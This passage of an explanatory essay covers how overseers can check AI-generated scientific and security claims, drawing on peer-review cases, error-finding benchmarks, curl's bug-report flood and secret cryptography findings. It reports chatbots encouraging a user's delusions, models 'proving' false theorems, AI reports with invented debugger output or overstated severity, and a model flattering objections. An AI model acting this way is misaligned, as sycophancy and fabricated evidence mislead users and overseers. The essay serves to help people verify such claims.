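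OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. In a later test with a simulated delusional user, newer ChatGPT and Claude models resisted the delusions but Grok and Gemini encouraged them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. Gemini had helped to rescue Brooks, so a brand's behaviour in one case doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

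### Self-tests for people in his position

In September 2025 a writer called eggsyntax published a guide on the forum LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*. It lists warning signs, including a long discussion in which a model confirms the breakthrough, invented terminology, words such as "recursive" and "quantum", and no previous publications in the field. The reader should then:

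1. Open a leading model that has never discussed the idea, with memory and personalization switched off.
2. Decide how much weight to give its answer before seeing it.
3. Attach a description without saying whose work it is, and ask for a critical analysis with probabilities for several explanations, one of which is that the author has fooled themselves.
4. State a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, publish the prediction in advance, and run the experiment.
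5. Only then write a short version and ask other people for comments.

The guide also warns against showing a critical answer to the original chatbot, which will probably argue it away.

The second step matters most, because someone who wants the idea to be true can always find a reason to discount a bad verdict. One reader commented on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* that the warning signs closely matched their project. They felt crushed, half-convinced themselves that the guide didn't apply because the AI had only organized their reasoning, and carried on. Another commenter suggested asking a model to search for prior art instead of asking whether the idea is new, because models too readily say that it is. Eggsyntax planned to stop recommending Gemini because it was too sycophantic even with the careful prompt.

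An overseer can run the first three steps on any claim in minutes. A claimant who has already done the fourth deserves much more attention.

### AI-written papers in peer review

In March 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI Scientist v2 had written a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. Sakana's staff chose three of the system's papers to submit. One, which reported that a training method had not worked, received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. That was enough for acceptance, but the company withdrew it as planned. Sakana found citation errors in its system's papers and judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

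Such workshops accept roughly 60 to 70% of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 60% chance, the chance that at least one would get in was 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. One acceptance out of three is about half the usual rate, although three papers are too few to judge the system by. Another company, Intology, later got a paper by its system Zochi into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, which is harder than getting into a workshop.

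Peer reviewers normally read a paper without running its code. The FabScore audit found fabrications in over half of the papers that the Agents4Science conference accepted, and in a larger share of those it rejected. The reviewers, who included AI systems, could therefore somewhat distinguish good papers from bad, but they still accepted papers whose results did not match their own files.

### Stephen Hsu's paper

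A more revealing case involved a good journal, an experienced physicist and several AI checkers. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law governing how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state, a property physicists call linearity. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asked whether a theory without linearity could be compatible with relativity.

Relativity allows observers to divide spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and predictions must not depend on the choice. Hsu derived a condition for this, which is that if you move the present forward slightly at two distant places, the order must not matter. He concluded that nonlinear theories violate this condition.

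In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea of a paper that *Physics Letters B* accepted after peer review. GPT-5 proposed the idea while discussing one of his older papers. Hsu used copies of GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, some to generate each step and others to verify it. The accepted paper's acknowledgements mention AI mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work, so the referees may not have known where the idea came from.

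Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the condition tests for something else. A theory is *local* if what happens at a point depends directly only on conditions at that point. Applying the condition to four kinds of theory gives this pattern:

| | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes, if operations at distant points can be done in either order |
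| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

The result depends on whether the theory is local, not on whether it is linear. The local nonlinear theory in the table is Steven Weinberg's from 1989. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed soon afterwards that it would allow faster-than-light signals, so Hsu's condition does not rule out the best-known theory that it should.

Hsu's paper does acknowledge the "if" in the table, and argues that nonlinear theories break that assumption. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, replied that a local nonlinear theory preserves the assumption, so Hsu's central claim is incorrect. Oppenheim and Diósi both conclude that Hsu's argument fails, but they disagree about Weinberg's theory. Oppenheim thinks it violates relativity, while Diósi thinks its equations remain consistent with relativity even though it permits faster-than-light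 signals.

Hsu answered in the comments under Oppenheim's blog post. He pointed to a newer nonlinear theory by Kaplan and Rajendran, designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. The theory fails Hsu's condition, and he suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, agrees that ruling out such theories would be useful, even if the condition misses others. But the Kaplan–Rajendran theory is nonlocal, so its failure fits Oppenheim's pattern. Kajuri also found a 1994 result that undermines the framework Hsu started from. Hsu replied that the result concerns evolution between distant moments, whereas his condition concerns tiny steps. His replies defend a use for the condition, but they don't support the conclusion about nonlinear theories in general.

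Hsu, the models he used as checkers and the journal's referees all missed the mistake. Oppenheim missed it at first too. He originally wrote in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that the paper was unnecessary but he had no reason to think it wrong, and he added the more serious objection after a closer look. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit expects many more papers with errors that only an expert can readily find, and too few experts to find them.

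Careful recalculation can work well. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that a group of physicists spent a week checking calculations by hand after GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for collisions between gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist who supervised Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper also found expert knowledge essential for judging its accuracy. But much of Hsu's algebra was sound, and the main problem was that it addressed a different question. Trying the condition on theories whose status physicists already knew was the quickest way to expose that problem. An overseer can ask any claimant with a new test or criterion to try it on at least one known case that should pass and one that should fail.

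### How well people and programs predict replication

SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, measured reviewers' judgment on a large scale. Its researchers collected published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, had people and programs predict which would hold up, and repeated many of the studies. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims, or 55%, showed a statistically significant result in the original direction when the studies were repeated.

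People's predictions were right 76 to 78% of the time at best, according to Jones (2026). Always predicting success would have been right for about 55% of those 274 claims, so expert opinion was informative but still wrong about roughly one claim in four. The programs did much worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that their systems matched human opinions modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. The developers had built them to predict expert assessments rather than replication itself.

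The SCORE programme also looked for quicker ways to assess credibility. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that does well on one may do badly on another. Jones notes that newer AI systems predict replication far better than SCORE's did. But the claims studied were made by people and already published in journals, and a reviewer who is good at judging psychology experiments may be no use at judging claims about batteries.

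Another DARPA programme, *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024), is closer to the vetting of inventions. It invited proposals for computational methods of assessing whether a technical claim is feasible. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three groups seek to automate how to assess enabling technologies*, the systems break a claim into a chain of reasoning and evaluate each link, while a separate team builds a set of claims with known answers to test them on. One purpose is to stop the United States from chasing exaggerated foreign claims, such as a reported Chinese advance in quantum code-breaking. Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* describes the programme as being at its first demonstrations, so it has no track record yet. Breaking up a claim is still sensible, because it makes reviewers identify which link they reject.

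### AI reviewers looking for errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of real errors in scientific papers, each admitted by the authors or described in a retraction notice. A model reads a paper and reports the errors it finds. *Recall* is the share of known errors the model finds, and *precision* is the share of its reports that match a known error.

The benchmark has 83 papers containing 91 recorded errors. The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, and *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* reports that all the others scored close to zero. For each correct report, o3 made about 15 that matched none of the recorded errors. Some of those may have been real but unrecorded errors, so the true precision was probably somewhat higher.

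Newer models are much better at finding errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because it covers only part of the benchmark. Google's researchers infer that one such pass on every submission to a preprint server would have caught more than half of these errors in advance. But a known error counts as found if it appears anywhere in the model's report, so an author would still have to pick it out from any false alarms and accept that it was an error.

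A clean report from an AI reviewer can be weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that half of 100 papers contain a serious error, and that the reviewer finds it in half of those and wrongly reports one in a fifth of the sound papers. It passes 25 flawed papers and 40 sound ones, so a paper that passes still has a 38% chance of being flawed. An objection is more useful, because somebody can check it. At a 2026 conference on theoretical computer science, authors could use a Gemini-based tool to look for mistakes before they submitted. Their response was strongly positive, according to a comment on Woit's post. Authors know their own proofs well enough to dismiss a false alarm quickly, which an overseer often can't do.

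### Asking a model to prove something false

Other benchmarks test whether a model resists a false claim that the user seems to believe. *BrokenMath* (2025) starts with theorems from that year's advanced competitions. A language model changes each one into a plausible falsehood, an expert checks that it is false, and the model under test is asked to prove it. The ideal answer disproves the statement and restores the original theorem. GPT-5 did best but still accepted the falsehood 29% of the time. Several remedies reduced that rate, but none brought it to zero.

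GPT-5 is now an old model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test, BrokenArXiv, which bases its false statements on recent research papers and adds more each month. A model scores zero if it claims to have proved a statement and three points if it explicitly calls the statement false. An overseer who doesn't trust published scores can make a small version of this test by changing one number or condition in a claim known to be true.

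### Why several reviewers can share one error

A second approval adds much only if the reviewers make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 500 recipes, it raised a recipe's chance of working from 4% to 44% because the reviewers' mistakes were independent. If the second reviewer is instead fooled by 80% of the 25 bad recipes that fooled the first, about 20 bad ones remain alongside the good one, and each remaining recipe's chance of working is still below 5%.

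AI reviewers can make the same mistakes for several reasons. Developers train them on much the same text, so they may miss the same obscure paper, and they may all favor polished prose. If they all read the claimant's summary first, they also all start without whatever it leaves out. Hsu's checkers came from three companies and still approved his argument. When Oppenheim later asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, none found the central error without a hint.

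Human reviewers' opinions are not fully independent, because reviewers share textbooks, hear each other's views, and may be asking the same AI models. Woit cites a report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review. If three professors on a panel each consulted the same chatbot, their reviews may amount to little more than one opinion.

On SPOT, a model that reviewed the same papers eight times rarely found the same errors again, so a repeat review can catch errors that an earlier one missed. If each run independently finds 20% of the errors, eight runs together find about 83% of them (1 − 0.8⁸). Repeating a review is an easy way to collect more objections, but it also adds false alarms. It doesn't help with errors that the model misses every time, so eight approvals from one model should not be counted as eight independent approvals.

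### What a stated confidence is worth

A model's stated confidence is informative only if someone has compared such ratings with outcomes on similar claims. Suppose an overseer gives a model past proposals for chip materials that laboratories have since tested. The model gives 90% confidence to 20 of them, and 11 of those work. The overseer should then read "90%" as about 55% for proposals of that kind, though with only 20 cases the true figure could be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. On SPOT, the models' confidence was low for everything, so it couldn't help anyone choose which reports to believe.

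Even good calibration may not carry over to another field. After SCORE, the Center for Open Science ran a public contest for AI systems that predict whether findings will replicate. The first two rounds used SCORE's results, and the third used 41 results from research on health behaviour. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have anchored their predictions to the earlier replication rate, which was about ten percentage points higher than the new one. The sample was small, but an overseer who calibrated a model on ordinary alloys and then used it on films three atoms thick would run the same risk.

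### Getting a better opinion

An overseer could combine these precautions when checking the C₃H film from the materials test. The reviewer should be a model in a new session with its memory off. It should receive the recipe and the claimed conductivity, but not the original model's arguments or any hint of who hopes the film will work.

The overseer should then ask a model for the strongest case against the claim. A model will nearly always produce one, so getting one doesn't show that the claim is wrong. The case has to include something another person can check, such as a published measurement on a similar film or the step in the recipe that would fail, and not just a remark like "the conductivity seems optimistic."

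A model may also accept objections too easily. After Oppenheim explained his objection to Hsu's paper, GPT-5.1 called his challenge "exactly the right one". He had good grounds for the objection, but the model might have said the same about a bad one. The overseer can test this by raising a deliberately mistaken objection in a separate session.

Reviewers from different sources help most when they use different methods. A second language model is less useful than a program that calculates the film's conductivity from its structure, or a thin-film specialist who records a verdict before seeing any others. The specialist's time costs the most, so the models should review the claim first. After recording a verdict, the specialist should see only those of the models' objections that can be checked.

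Finally, the overseer should include two controls that look like the real proposal: a film that laboratories have made and measured, and a copy of its recipe with one change that makes it fail. If a reviewer approves the altered recipe or rejects the existing film, the overseer should disregard its opinion of C₃H.

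## Limited checking capacity and secret evidence

An AI system can write a claim for a few cents, but checking one takes somebody's time, so an overseer may receive far more claims than any laboratory or panel of specialists could test. Other claims rest on evidence that the claimant refuses to show. In both cases, the overseer has to decide with less evidence than they would like.

### More filings and more untested ideas

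An Australian inventor can start with a provisional patent application, which sets the date examiners will later use to judge novelty and gives the inventor 12 months to file a complete application. According to IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026), inventors filed 4,343 provisional applications in 2024 and 6,867 in 2025, a rise of 58.1%. In 2025, 52% of applicants filed without a patent attorney, up from 27% a year earlier, and 63% had never applied for a patent before, up from about 42% over the previous four years.

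Assuming applicants with and without attorneys filed the same number of applications each, self-filed applications tripled, from about 1,170 to 3,570, while attorney-filed applications rose only from about 3,170 to 3,300. Summerfield (2025), in *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?*, found a similar split in the first ten months of 2025 and could think of only one plausible cause, cheap generative AI. IP Australia says only that the pattern is "consistent with" AI and other digital tools making applications easier to draft.

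The timing fits, and people without attorneys have the most to gain from a cheap drafting tool. But the counts don't show who used AI or what for. An applicant may have asked a chatbot to describe a working pump or to invent one. The counts also don't measure quality, because the office doesn't examine provisional applications. It does examine complete ones, but their number hardly changed, at roughly 30,000 in both years. Any surge of weak applications would reach examiners only as the 12 months run out. The share of these provisionals that become complete applications and pass examination will be much better evidence.

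Scientists report a similar build-up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the researchers' own impressions, and a longer list of ideas doesn't mean the ideas are worse. Most of the team works for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI systems, but reporting a growing backlog does little to promote those systems.

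Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2025), Cornelio, Ito and colleagues want to automate more of the checking, for example with programs that test whether a proposed formula follows from accepted theory. They acknowledge that such programs so far handle only certain kinds of problems in the physical sciences.

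### What a check does to 1,000 claims

Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are true, and has a check that passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The check passes 19 true claims and 49 false ones, so 28% of the accepted claims are true. A second, independent check with the same accuracy leaves about 18 true claims and two or three false ones, which raises the true share to 88%.

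The gain shrinks quickly if the second check is fooled by the same claims:

| Share of the 49 false claims that also pass the second check | False claims left | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2.5 | 88% |
| 20% | 10 | 65% |
| 50% | 25 | 42% |
| 80% | 39 | 32% |

A second check that repeats every mistake, as a similar language model might, passes the same 68 claims, and the share stays at 28%.

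Careless claimants make the results worse even if the checks remain equally accurate. Suppose they add 9,000 false claims. One check now passes 19 true claims and 499 false ones, so less than 4% of the accepted claims are true. After two independent checks, 42% are true, compared with 88% before the false claims were added.

When a laboratory can run only a few expensive tests, the earlier checks determine how many true claims it tests. With 20 tests a year, it will test on average less than one true claim if it picks at random from the original 1,000. It will test five or six if it picks from the claims that passed one check, and 17 or 18 if it picks from those that passed two independent checks.

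### When an expensive test is worth running

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given the checks so far. Let *V* be the gain from accepting it if it is true, *L* the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *C* the cost of a test that always gives the right answer. The overseer can:

- refuse the claim without testing it, and gain nothing;
- accept it without testing, for an expected gain of *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*;
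- test it and accept it only if it passes, for an expected gain of *pV* − *C*.

Testing is better than refusing when *pV* > *C*, and better than accepting untested when (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*. So the test is worth its cost when

*C* ÷ *V* < *p* < 1 − *C* ÷ *L*.

Suppose a chip maker would gain $1 million from a film that works and lose $200,000 by preparing a production line for one that doesn't. Growing and measuring a sample to test the film costs $30,000. The test is worth running if the film's chance of working is between 3% and 85%. An unchecked claim from the pile of 1,000, at 2%, is too unlikely to be worth testing. A claim that has passed one check, at 28%, is worth testing. After two independent checks, at 88%, the chip maker would do better to prepare the line without testing.

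A test that makes mistakes is worth less. If it passes 95% of the films that work and 5% of those that don't, the range of confidence in which it is worth running narrows to between about 4% and 67%. The size of the possible loss matters much more. If accepting a false claim would cost $20 million, as it might with a harmful drug, a perfectly accurate $30,000 test is worth running unless the overseer is already more than 99.8% sure the claim is true.

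The same figures show why cheap checks should come first. Testing all 1,000 films would cost $30 million, or $1.5 million for each one that works. Reviewing every proposal at $500 each and testing only the 68 that pass would cost about $2.5 million, or roughly $134,000 for each working film found, though the review would wrongly reject one film that works.

Even a cheap check can cost far more than producing the claim. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the programmer Daniel Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI system scanned a business application for security flaws for $315 and reported 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer's first look at the findings cost $128,000, or $36 per finding, compared with about 9 cents to produce each one.

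### The curl project

Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for moving data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and there may be 30 billion copies of it. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. The rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000 when Brockmeier (2026) described them in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By the time the scheme ended, it had found 87 real flaws for a little over $100,000.

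About one in six security reports sent to curl used to describe a real flaw. In 2025 the rate fell below one in 20, as people submitted chatbot claims without checking them. One report that May detailed an attack and included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, but the output was made up and the supposedly faulty function did not exist. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that seven people assessed three or four reports a week, and that each report took from hours to several days. At four hours per report, finding one real flaw took about 24 hours of work at the earlier rate and more than 80 at the 2025 rate.

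The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By April, invented reports had practically disappeared, and 15 to 16% of reports were again real security flaws (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). But developers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably contributed more to the change than curl's decision did.

The reports improved, but the work did not decrease because there were many more of them. In the post *The pressure*, Stenberg describes more than one report a day, four or five times the rate of 2024, and long days spent on little else. In the weekly report of 24 October 2026, Stenberg mentions about ten reports a day over a weekend and the days after it. At four hours each, a full week at that rate would take 280 hours, or 40 hours for each of the seven people on the 2025 team.

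On 26 October the curl project started handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Severe flaws stay private. A reporter could mistake a severe flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a problem.

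Overstatement is common, even in good reports. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 reports of security flaws, and the maintainers confirmed five of them (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Another 36 described ordinary bugs, and three described things that weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

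Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real fault, but only 11% identified the security flaw they claimed, partly because the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. An overseer tracking an AI system's accuracy should record both numbers, because a system that is nearly always right about the facts may still be wrong about how much they matter.

### Deterring careless claims

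#### Fees

A fee makes people think before they submit. One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying back $20 if the flaw is real, so reporters would profit only if they were right more than half the time.

The deposit for sending a report has to grow with the reward. Suppose reporters lose a deposit *D* if they are wrong, and get it back with a reward *R* if they are right. A report with a probability *p* of being right is worth sending when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*D*. To deter someone with a 2% chance of being right, the deposit must be just over $10 for a $500 reward, but about $204 for a $10,000 reward.

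Stenberg has so far rejected charging a fee because international payments and disputed charges would make more work, and some people with real findings would not or could not pay. A patent application fee is likewise hardest on a lone inventor, while a company that can afford thousands of speculative filings may hardly notice it.

#### Declarations and the duty of candour

The curl project began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI, but this worked for only the first few reports before people started hiding their AI use (Brockmeier). By October 2026 the answer would have been useless anyway, because every recent report involved AI to some extent (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026). Asking claimants what they have checked is more useful.

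US patent law comes closer to that. Under the *duty of candour*, inventors, attorneys and others closely involved in an application must tell the patent office anything they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent. USPTO guidance from 2024 adds no general duty to report the use of AI. But anyone who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and under the guidance, assuming an AI tool is accurate is not a reasonable inquiry. This partly deals with people who pass on a model's invented measurement in good faith, since they may have broken the rules by not checking it.

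These duties exclude almost no honest applicants, but they most strongly deter people with something to lose, such as an attorney who risks their career by signing carelessly. First-time applicants without an attorney may not know that the duties exist, and in Australia this group grew fastest.

#### Required evidence

Someone reporting a flaw can attach a small program that triggers it, for the recipient to run. Stenberg finds that AI tools now often write good programs of this kind, so providing one takes an honest reporter little effort. The recipient has to run the program because a model can write a convincing record of a test that never took place.

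In slower fields, requiring evidence may exclude people who cannot afford to produce it. This is also the main objection to making inventors build a prototype before they file for a patent. A sponsor or a shared laboratory could help some people produce the evidence.

#### Closing the channel

The curl project withdrew its rewards but kept accepting reports. Stenberg argues that it had to, because ignoring a real flaw found by an AI system would leave users exposed. However, withdrawing the rewards removed an incentive for skilled researchers who had reported real flaws, and some of them may now spend their time elsewhere.

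The project also limits each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. A limit like this doesn't affect occasional contributors, but it slows down prolific ones, whether their work is good or bad. It works only if people can't easily open new accounts. Reporters whom curl had banned could return by doing so.

Refusing to examine any claims excludes everyone with a true one. It makes sense only if almost none of the claims could be true, as with the perpetual motion machines that the French Academy refused to examine. For most other claims, an overseer would do better to require evidence that is easy to check, and to charge a deposit only if that fails.

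### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Some claimants withhold their evidence because publishing it would be dangerous. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

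Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

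The public does not know:

- which algorithms have the weaknesses;
- whether an attacker could break them completely, or only with somewhat less work than before;
- how the researchers found the weaknesses, and how much of the work the models did;
- exactly when each company found them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the only other details. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The discovery was unrelated to a paper on possible weaknesses in post-quantum algorithms that Anthropic had published that Monday. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. His agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified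 channels. Outsiders can't tell whether it relied on American analysis, in which case its confirmation would not be independent of the NSA's warning.

An outsider can still reasonably conclude that at least one algorithm in use has a real weakness. Both governments employ cryptographers who could check the finding, and neither had much to gain from endorsing a mistake. The companies are also taking on the trouble and expense of migrating early. Their word alone would be weaker evidence, because the finding advertises their models.

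It is much harder to say how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, describes online rumours that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two widely used families of methods, were badly damaged or broken. The announcements don't support these rumours. Johnson takes the joint statement to suggest that the companies are not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography, which is possible but goes beyond the statement's wording. A complete break would also pose no immediate threat to the public if only two companies and a few governments knew how to carry it out. Whitehouse's remark that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" is consistent with both possibilities.

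Most organisations can act on the warning without settling this first. The British agency already wanted the most important systems to move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and it has not changed that date. A bank that follows the plan is protected whether the weaknesses turn out to be small or large.

### Proving an attack without publishing it

Anthropic was more open about some earlier findings. Its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company could publish both.

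The two attacks need very different checks, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains. The HAWK attack recovers keys for a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it forges signatures. The AES result speeds up an attack that is still impractical to run. A Lean proof can help verify that result, but an expert has to check that the formal statement describes the real attack.

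A claimant could prove a complete break of a signature scheme without revealing the method. A stranger would create a new key pair, keep the private key secret and ask the claimant to sign a newly chosen sentence. A valid signature would be very strong evidence of the break. But it would also show everyone which scheme to attack, and other teams with their own AI systems might soon find the method.

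A smaller weakness can't be proved that way. Suppose breaking a key used to take 2¹²⁸ steps and the new method takes 2¹¹⁰, which is more than 260,000 times faster. A computer doing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 41 million years. The claimant can demonstrate the method on a smaller key, but someone has to examine the argument that it works as well on a full-sized one.

### METR's reviews

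METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published conclusions based partly on evidence that readers can't see. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

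A reader can't check that estimate, but has more information for judging it than for judging the cryptography announcement. METR is a named reviewer outside the company, it had access to internal data, and the public version says that the redactions removed important evidence. METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic would not have wanted. In October it tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but called the company's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. It also disclosed that examples missing from the public version had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

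Every reviewer of secret evidence should have to make that last disclosure. A sentence such as "the redacted material makes the claim less likely" reveals almost nothing about the material and shows readers which way to adjust their confidence. Without it, they may assume that the hidden evidence supports the claim.

### Partial remedies

*Trusted examiners* can look at secret evidence for everyone else. Ideally, somebody other than the claimant chooses them, and they can publish a negative verdict without permission. Few arrangements meet this ideal. Anthropic can't veto reports by the METR staff it has let in, but it can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can also ask its outside assessors to delay publication. In a small field, nearly every qualified examiner may have worked for the claimant or hope to.

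Examiners can check some claims by measurement alone. The National Bureau of Standards tested Newman's energy machine without taking it apart. Likewise, a company with a secret recipe for the C₃H film could send a sample to an independent laboratory without disclosing the recipe. This would show whether the sample works, but not whether anyone else could make it.

*Dated cryptographic commitments* let claimants prove later what they had written earlier. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and nobody can practically find a second file that gives the same string. The claimant:

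1. writes down the claim and the evidence, and adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents;
2. computes the string and publishes it somewhere with a reliable date;
3. releases the file when it is safe to do so, and anyone can recompute the string and compare.

If Anthropic and OpenAI had each done this on the day of their discovery, they could later prove when each had its result. That would support their statement that they worked separately, although it couldn't rule out a leak. Commitments should also still be safe, because the companies say the post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards is built from hash functions.

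A commitment shows that a file is old, but not that its contents are correct. A dishonest claimant could also make many commitments and reveal only the best. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who publishes a commitment to each is certain to have one perfect set. The claimant should therefore number the commitments in advance and open all of them.

*Delayed publication* is the usual practice for security flaws. The finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, and publishes the details once a fix is available or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a claimant with weak evidence would have a reason to postpone publication indefinitely. Setting a deadline is harder for a weakness in the mathematics of cryptography, because replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years. An attacker may also have stored old encrypted messages, which the replacement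 won't protect.

Secrecy may not last until the deadline. Several people running similar AI tools on curl now find the same flaws, and the companies note in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. A claimant who asks for a delay should therefore say what would end it early, such as another team publishing the same attack. If the evidence is still secret after the deadline, the overseer should trust the claim less.
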